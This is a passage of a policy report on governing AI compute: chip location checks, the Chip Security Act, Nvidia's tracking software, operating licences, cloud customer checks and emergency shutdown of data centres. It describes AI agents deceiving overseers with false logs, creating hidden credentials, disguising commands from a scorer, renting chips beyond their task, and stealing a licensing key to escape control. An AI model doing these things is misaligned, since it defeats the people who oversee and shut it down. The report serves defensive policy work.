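A missed report therefore has to count as a warning. If a million chips are due to report each day and 0.1 per cent fail to do so for innocent reasons, the regulator receives 1,000 false alarms a day. A grace period of a week or two would remove most of them, but it would also give smugglers more time before anyone investigated. Chips that still had not reported by then would get the video tour or visit that Avellar recommends.

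### What the checks cost

Signal checks are cheap, but published cost estimates vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Ansari, this assumes several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, 40 servers would cost $1 million in one year, so the lower estimate works only with much cheaper servers. That is possible, since a demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary rented Google servers.

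Inspections cover less for the same money. If an official costs $240,000 a year and can make 50 visits, each visit costs $4,800 before travel, and $2.5 million pays for about 520 visits. The smaller landmark network would also cost $2.5 million, and it could check every connected chip every day. But an inspector can find a chip that someone has unplugged and stored away.

A company's sworn statement is worth little unless somebody has counted the chips, because the company may have diverted them itself. In September 2026 CSET concluded that signal checks were the cheapest of these methods, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. According to the same report, they are also the hardest to evade. If both findings are right, a government has little reason to rely on sworn statements alone, except for companies it already trusts.

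### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a check of this kind for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had approved attaching it and two other bills on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach the Act. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

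Eastland's unnamed sources said that the chip bills had changed very little. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a complete version from the summer, is therefore a reasonable guide, though the final wording may differ. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it on 28 June as an addition to the House defence bill. The amendment gives the Commerce Department one year to put the system in place. The dates below assume that the president signs on 31 December 2026.

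| Deadline | Date | Duty of the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 31 December 2026 | Start studying the possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |

The first version of the bill allowed only 180 days, according to Transformer.

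The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The department may accept regular on-site audits, statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, delay checks through a landmark server, or any other method that gives significant confidence. The bill calls the company statements "attestations", although they involve no cryptography. The department may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A law with this wording could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to respond to a signal.

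Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for calling inspections "periodic". That word does not require surprise visits, so owners could have time to prepare. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Huizenga's version uses the same word. The department could fix this in its rules without going back to Congress.

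The department may also keep a record of exported chips with their locations and current users, which would amount to a registry of chips outside the United States. It may, but need not, require companies to report chips that fail the check. It may waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and harm national security, and if foreign chips outside the rules have become plentiful enough to undermine them. The bill does not require the department to mandate a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware, but it does not forbid this either, which leaves open whether the department could mandate a kill switch under another law.

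The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the bill to require ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. These employees would write rules, process licences and prepare reports. CBO does not list following up alarms among their tasks.

### Whether it can be done

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby for American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond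 to the magazine's questions about his account.

Foster is an interested party recalling a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia has publicly acknowledged it could build a system to transmit limited data, including location. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

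The stronger part of the industry's claim is that location checks are untested. Alphabet tracks chips in its own buildings, where nobody is trying to deceive it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, says that location technologies can be brittle and have not been proven at scale, though Ansari considers special equipment for faking locations in large numbers only a theoretical concern so far. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the industry is creating a Catch-22 by demanding validation at global scale before anyone may deploy the system. The bill allows rules to vary by region, so a trial could start with one chip model in a few countries where diversion is common.

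### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive Jensen Huang faced the Senate, Nvidia announced its own location check. The company will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they can show which chips they have, and where, in Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the rule covers only some of these providers, and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery.

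Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as a free, voluntary tool for companies to monitor their own chips. According to TecnoAndroid, the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The readings include power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, and a certificate built into each chip signs them, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which cites the British technology site The Register.

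Readings of power use and network traffic reveal more than a delay check does. Ansari cites research in which software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals that included both. A location check that returns only a signed random number discloses nothing about the customer's work, but a stream of power readings could disclose a good deal. A government that wants only a chip's location should therefore not ask for other data.

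The requirement has large gaps so far. Nvidia has given no start date and disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. TecnoAndroid says cryptographic attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude the older H100. Above all, the owner installs the program, so Nvidia can identify a diverted chip only by its failure to report. Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report with the chips it sold, and act on any that are missing.

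### Permission to run

An operating licence could switch off a diverted chip, which even a perfect location check cannot do. The licence is a renewable digital permission, and a chip without it would stop or slow down, much as some software stops when a subscription lapses. The designs that Ansari surveys differ in detail, but a licence would work roughly as follows.

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing office, along with its signed identity and perhaps the result of a location check.
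2. The office looks the chip up. It checks that the owner may have it, that it is in the right country and that nobody has reported it stolen.
3. If everything is in order, the office signs a licence that contains the random number and an allowance, such as a month of use or a fixed amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the office's signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. The random number ensures that an old licence will not work again.
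5. The chip reduces its allowance as it computes, and asks for a new licence before the allowance runs out.
6. If no licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, it falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

The licensing office can stop a chip by declining to renew its licence. This requires no order to the chip, so it works even when the owner has disconnected the chip from the internet.

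Petrie has designed the circuits for a version of this. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each guarding logic that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave room for defences against physical attack.

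If licences last 30 days, a chip diverted at a random moment runs for another 15 days on average, and 30 at most. One-day licences would stop it within a day, but if the licensing office went offline for longer than that, every chip that depends on it would stop, including those in hospitals. Licences can control who keeps computing power over weeks or months, but even one-day licences are too slow to halt an AI system that is already causing damage.

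Software would approve nearly all renewals, because a million chips with 30-day licences would need more than 33,000 a day. An official who signs each day's batch without reading it is in the same position as the night manager with her "30 MW plan ready" button. People could still set the renewal rules and decide on refusals, if the office sends those to someone with time to examine them.

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act contains only the tracking. According to Infobae, he now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. He will have more allies, because the November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).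 President Trump, a close ally of Nvidia's chief executive, would still have to sign the bill.

### Flexible hardware guarantees

A plain licence can only permit or block a chip's use. Petrie and co-authors propose a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In this design, a second processor sits next to the AI chip, and both are sealed in a protective enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can count the chip's computations, record which data went into a training run, and enforce rules. The rules are software, so the people in charge can change them without replacing the chip.

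A developer could use FlexHEG to show an inspector, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed size. The developer could also prove that a chip was not used for a secret project, provided the guarantee processor accounts for all the computation the chip performed. Such proofs would be most useful in agreements between states. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

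Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is technically feasible but, according to Ansari, they also warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip, which could decide whether anyone buys it. The co-authors have also largely given up on their original idea of a chip that checks its own compliance fully automatically, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. That is probably good for human control, because when a rule runs without any official involved, nobody is there to notice if it produces an absurd result.

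### How ready the hardware is

These devices are not all equally available, though policy papers often discuss them as if they were. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and grades each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the grades most relevant to chips.

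| Mechanism | Ansari's grade, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Counting computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
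| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and operating licences in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The grades come from published literature, not tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. At least one grade is already out of date, because Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. Location checks by software now work for owners who cooperate but remain unproven against those who do not.

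The controls in the bottom half of the table will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari argues that this could be too late, because the controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. If a government waits for clear evidence of danger before funding the research, it may no longer be able to make the world's chipmakers adopt the controls.

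### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-proof device would resist every attempt to alter it, while a tamper-evident device can be altered, but not without leaving a trace. Ansari argues that chips need only be tamper-evident to be useful against states, and takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its inspectors try to make sure that any misuse of nuclear material leaves evidence, but they do not make misuse physically impossible.

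How much protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly try software tricks, which signed firmware can stop. A well-funded criminal group could attack the electronics of individual chips. A state could take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be extremely expensive. It would do better to tamper with the design or the manufacturing process, so that every chip has the same hidden flaw. Inspectors who examine finished chips in the field could easily miss the flaw.

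Under the tamper-evident standard, evidence of tampering helps only if someone looks for it, and no American inspector will open a smuggled server in China. Ansari does not discuss this weakness. Protection on smuggled chips has to cost more to defeat than the smuggler gains by defeating it. A smuggler who makes an extra $20,000 on a $40,000 chip can spend almost all of that $20,000 on disabling its licence and still profit. The regulator also has to estimate the cost of repeating an attack as well as inventing it, because an attack that first took months of research may take only an hour by the thousandth chip.

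### A stolen or lost key

Operating licences give whoever holds the office's signing key great power over the chips. The harm a thief could do with the key depends on the design. If chips obey signed orders to stop, or accept new firmware with the same signature, a thief could disable a large share of the world's AI computing within hours. If chips accept only renewals, a thief couldn't stop any chips directly, but could license any number of smuggled ones. And if the office loses the key, or an attacker destroys it, each chip will stop when its licence runs out.

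An AI system could steal the key that issues licences and use it to license its own hardware. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were after something much less valuable.

A renewals-only design is therefore safer, and splitting the key is safer still. Suppose five institutions each hold a share, any three can sign, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief. The chance that a thief obtains at least three shares is about 0.12 per cent. If each institution is also unavailable 5 per cent of the time, the chance that too few are available to sign is the same 0.12 per cent. Requiring all five would make theft almost impossible, but signing would fail about 23 per cent of the time. The FlexHEG proposal includes two options, giving every government a veto or requiring only a majority, and these figures are a reason to prefer a majority. The calculation assumes that the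 institutions fail independently, but if all five use the same software, one flaw could expose them all.

A compromised private key is hard to replace when the manufacturer has built the matching public key permanently into the circuit. Designers could include several public keys from the start and keep the private keys in separate vaults, so that the office can switch to a spare.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

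In March 2026 Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade body, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. He said friendly countries would then have to choose between the faster American chip and the one that seemed more private. He also objected that the version of the bill then before Congress mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run. Huizenga's June version no longer contains that phrase.

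Flynn himself calls allies' worries about American technology unfounded, but buyers act on unfounded worries too. Supporters reply that location checks could open markets. The US government now restricts sales to whole countries because it can't tell where the chips will end up, and IAPS argues that a reliable check would reduce the need for these bans. A tracked American chip may be the only kind a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf can get. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale, and that gap matters more than any advertising. Neither side has offered evidence of how many customers would switch.

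The objection is much stronger against operating licences. A location check only shows the US government where a chip is, but a licence would let that government, or whoever runs the licensing office, shut down a foreign country's hospitals, banks and ministries by letting the licence lapse. Even a government that isn't hostile to the United States could refuse to accept that dependence. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds, regardless of whether it is technically feasible.

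### Abuse, and the Clipper chip

Governments could also abuse the power at home. Sastry and colleagues, who support controlling compute, warn that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse such tools. An official could withhold licences from a newspaper or a university as easily as from a smuggler. A law could reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusing a licence, requiring a named official to sign each refusal, and letting the owner keep computing during an appeal unless a court orders otherwise. The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the risk will first arise there with a bill like Foster's.

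Critics often compare chip controls with the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip for telephones from the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law says that only one commercial phone included it, and that political support collapsed once people understood the danger of weakening security on purpose. These critics argue that criminals and foreign spies will eventually find a way in through any mechanism a government builds into a chip.

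Supporters usually reply that a location check creates no such backdoor, because a landmark receives only a signed number and a time, not the content of conversations that the Clipper chip gave access to. According to AI Frontiers, they also argue that iPhones already have location functions and can even be disabled remotely if stolen.

The reply works for location checks, as long as they stay that simple, but not for operating licences. An owner chooses to lock a stolen iPhone, whereas an outside authority could use a chip's licence to stop the owner's own machine. A licence would reveal no data, but the Clipper comparison is still fair because the manufacturer would be adding a weakness that the customer does not want and cannot remove.

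### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and new rules only partly cover them. Location checks are more promising for these chips than operating licences, because recent Nvidia chips already contain the necessary keys and Petrie expects the firmware update to take modest work. Owners would have to install the update, though. Huizenga's text applies the new requirement when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip that stays with its first foreign owner. The Commerce Department could still verify the location of chips that had left the United States earlier.

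Nvidia could press its customers to update by making support and new orders conditional on it, but this would not affect smugglers, who get neither. Hardware licences on the Petrie model would not cover existing chips, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but during the years this takes, an unlicensed chip would be worth more on the black market because nobody could switch it off.

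## Checking who rents computing power

A chip registry and a location check lead to a chip's owner, not to the customer who rents it. Chinese companies made use of this. In the mid-2020s they could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

An AI agent could in principle also rent chips. Respondents to a 2021 US government consultation said that cloud providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers normally required an email address and a payment method, and an agent can have both. A provider would probably ask more questions about an order for thousands of chips, but an agent might need only 16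 chips to run one more copy of itself.

### What the provider checks

A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who a customer is and what the service is for. Banks have long done this to catch money laundering, and companies that rent out computing power could do something similar.

1. *Identity.* The customer gives a name, an address and, for a company, a registration number. The provider compares them with official documents or a company register.
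2. *Beneficial owner.* The provider finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer. A company in Singapore may belong to a holding company that belongs to a third firm in China, so the provider has to follow the chain to its end.
3. *Purpose.* The customer states what the computing is for. The provider can't confirm most of this, but it can notice a mismatch. A customer who signed up to host websites and then orders 4,000 AI chips should get a phone call.
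4. *Usage threshold.* Software can handle the first three steps for small customers. Once a customer's use passes a set amount, an employee of the provider reviews the account.
5. *Records.* The provider keeps the documents, along with the dates and amounts of use. Resellers have to do the same, because investigators who reach a reseller without records can go no further.
6. *Reports.* The provider informs the state of the cases that the law lists, and suspends the account if the law requires it.

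### The 2024 draft

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed a scheme for checking who rents computing power. They wanted the government to keep adjusting the scheme's threshold so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. They also saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a seller has little control over a chip after the sale. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Both works focus on companies that train advanced models, not on software that rents chips for itself.

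The US government was already working on a rule to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. A presidential order of January 2021 had told the Commerce Department to write one, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before anyone could trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report on AI training. In January 2024 the department published a draft covering both. American providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large model useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes, so a provider could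 not have avoided reporting by ignoring the signs.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed, based on a text from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. But by February 2026 the Trump administration was imposing customer checks through individual export deals and agreements with other countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

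### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a general rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

The rule concerns customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The main duties below are drawn mostly from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

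| Whom the rule binds | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of advanced chips and servers | A licence before supplying any foreign data centre that they know gives restricted companies more than the permitted computing power |
| Operators of foreign data centres | A licence before they start providing that much to restricted companies, even with chips they already have |
| Operators that provided it before the rule | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue |
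| Suppliers shipping to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence whatever the use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, in which case the supplier reports monthly |

The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), an official measure of a chip's speed. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do just 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. For example, a Japanese data centre company might rent 400 H100s at each of two linked sites to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The 800 chips add up to 12.7 million TPP, so a supplier that knows this needs a licence to sell the company more chips for those sites. The company could not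 avoid the rule by renting to an independent Singaporean firm that trains models for the Chinese one, because the rule covers computing "to or for" a restricted company.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A wider scheme should copy this provision because it gives data centres a commercial reason to learn who their customers are, since otherwise they may not get chips.

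Its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. BIS also maintains that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence wherever a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. A court may have to decide whether those assertions are right and whether BIS has authority over remote access.

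The rule leaves out most of what matters for human control of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since nobody has exported their chips, or customers without ties to a restricted country, wherever they rent. Even restricted companies may rent above the limit for software that only recommends products or content, provided that the supplier reports it. Most importantly, the rule applies according to who owns a customer, regardless of whether a person directs what the customer's software does. An American company's AI agent could therefore rent 10,000 chips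 in Virginia without triggering any of these duties.

### Where to set the usage threshold

TPP measures speed, so the November limit takes no account of how long a customer keeps the chips. A threshold for total use would. The calculation is

total operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100's TPP corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (15,832 divided by 16). Suppose a customer rents 4,000 of them for 75 days and achieves 40 per cent of peak speed. That gives

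4,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 6.48 × 10^6 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 operations

This is just over 10^25, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk. The customer has used 7.2 million chip-hours, which cost $14.4 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A customer with 758 H100s, the number that triggers the November rule, would need more than a year to use as many chip-hours.

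Suppose that every provider must review customers who pass 10^25 operations, and that the customer rents 2,000 chips from each of two providers. Each provider sees only about 5 × 10^24 operations, so neither reviews the customer, although the total and the price stay the same. If *n* providers share no information, a customer can use almost *n* times the threshold without a review. Splitting the training of a single model between providers slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over long connections. Work that consists of separate jobs, such as running many copies of a finished model, can be split with almost no slowdown.

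A central office could add up this customer's use across providers. If each provider reported every customer above 10^24 operations, the customer would have to spread the work over at least 11 providers to stay out of the reports. The office could match the reports only if all the providers had identified the same ultimate owner, so the total depends on the first two steps of the check. The November rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system. A supplier would not necessarily learn what the same customer rents from an unconnected competitor.

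Thresholds designed for training would miss an escaped AI agent running on a small number of chips. Sixteen H100s running for 30 days perform about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, a six-hundredth of the EU threshold, and cost about $23,000 to rent. A review threshold low enough to include them would also include many ordinary businesses. Providers therefore need to check every customer's identity when the account opens, and the threshold should determine only which customers they review more closely.

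### An AI agent with a real account

If an agent invents a company, a provider that consults the company register has a good chance of noticing. It is much harder to detect an agent using a real company's account. For example, a freight firm might give an agent its cloud login and tell it to keep the delivery forecasts up to date, and the agent might then rent 16 extra chips for a task that nobody gave it. The firm still has formal authority over the account, but the agent decides how to use it. The account passes every step of the check because the firm exists, its owners are known, and forecasting is a plausible purpose. The accounts department pays the bill because it is within budget.

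If OpenAI had rented the cluster that its agents got into, the provider's check would have shown a well-known customer in good standing.

Providers cannot simply require a person to be present for every rental, because companies routinely use ordinary scripts to start and stop machines as demand changes. Providers could add other safeguards, which prove different things.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
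|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | Someone has accepted responsibility and the provider can call them | That this person knows what is running |
| Agent identifier, a signed label on each request naming the software and its account | Which registered agent made the request | That an unlabelled request came from a person |
| Spending limit | That the account cannot cost more than a set sum | Who decided how to spend it |
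| Repeated human confirmation | That someone with the right credential approved at a certain time | That they understood or considered the request |

Of these measures, only the spending limit works when nobody is paying attention. At $2 per chip-hour, a limit of $5,000 a month would let the freight firm's agent run its 16 chips for six and a half days. But the limit fails if the agent can raise it or if the firm sets it far above its normal needs. An agent with access to several accounts can also spend up to the limit on each.

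Confirmation is better evidence that a person approved a rental if it requires something software can't operate, such as a physical security key that a person has to touch. It is weaker evidence when requests are frequent. If an agent makes 200 rental requests in an eight-hour day, an employee who confirms each of them has less than two and a half minutes per request and no time for other work. She will soon be approving requests without reading them. Only a test with deliberately faulty requests would show whether she still reads them.

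A sensible combination would start each account that an agent can use with a low spending limit. Only the named person could raise it, using a security key and a channel that the agent cannot reach. The freight firm might then have to confirm a request twice a month, and each request would state how many chips the agent would use and for what purpose. Agent identifiers would help the provider apply the lower limit to the right requests, but they depend on cooperation, since an agent with a human employee's login can omit its identifier. These measures would not stop a company from giving the security key to a careless employee, but they would identify that employee.

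### Cost and privacy

Most respondents to the 2021 consultation expected identity checks to burden cloud providers, many of which are small. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), an industry group's response to the draft rule, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. Suppose a thorough review takes ten hours at $100 an hour. The $1,000 cost is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the $14.4 million customer's bill, but about 20 times the price of renting one chip for a day. Small accounts therefore need a cheap automatic check. The 2024 draft allowed for differences in size and risk and would have exempted providers with good anti-abuse programmes, though some respondents wanted no exemptions.

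Some respondents also warned that foreign customers would leave for providers in other countries if the US government could restrict their accounts. This was a serious objection to a rule that covered only American providers. It is weaker against a rule like November's, which covers American chips in data centres anywhere in the world, although a customer could still use a provider with Chinese chips. Others thought that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Some will, but they will need a company with a believable owner, and investigators will have records to start from.

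On privacy, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure, and whether giving it to the government would violate personal privacy or trade secrets. They write mainly about chips that report on their own use, and recommend collecting only a few facts from them, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never the training data. The same limit would suit cloud checks, because a provider already counts chips and hours to prepare its bills and can apply a usage threshold without reading a customer's files.

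The government's copy of the information is the bigger worry. A law could leave identity documents with the provider, send the state only the names, owners and usage totals of customers above the threshold, and require a court order for anything more. Some respondents feared a conflict with European data protection law. BIS answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by exceptions, but European courts would make the final decision. Asking customers about their purpose is the most intrusive part of the check, because a newspaper or a law firm may have good reasons to keep its work secret. Below the threshold, a general answer such as "document search" should be enough.

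## Shutting down a data centre in an emergency

An emergency shutdown can mean stopping a model, a data centre or its power supply, and the press calls all three a kill switch. Shutting down one data centre "could be trivially easy", says Michael Vermeer of RAND in the newspaper article *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, because someone could cut the power or block the internet connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. These views are compatible, because Vermeer is talking about the physical act, while the white paper is about who may order it and what happens next.

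### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnecting the system from networks and revoking its credentials (passwords, keys and accounts) | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that no human knows about |
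| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Forcing a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owner of the building | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
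| 6. Disconnecting the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The white paper's example is an incident of intermediate severity. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

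Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. The firm also cannot cut off the agent by revoking its credentials, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's own billing account and nobody has a complete list of them. The original developer cannot shut the model down because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but may want a court order before cutting off a paying customer.

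Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why a power cut might become necessary: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so a planner should not multiply four small probabilities and conclude that all four will never happen together.

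There is some evidence for the deception. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary on the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, reports that investigators found agents disguising the commands they ran in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. However, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people who were trying to shut them down.

The white paper uses RAND's definition of loss of control, which covers only autonomous, general-purpose AI with unintended and potentially catastrophic effects. It excludes misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can give orders to an owner. Loss of control may be hard to tell apart from these cases at first. The firm in the example is also an owner and would probably be called first, but it couldn't stop its agent.

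### What the law allows today

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, among them difficulty finding the system, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that suddenly endangers people thousands of miles away.

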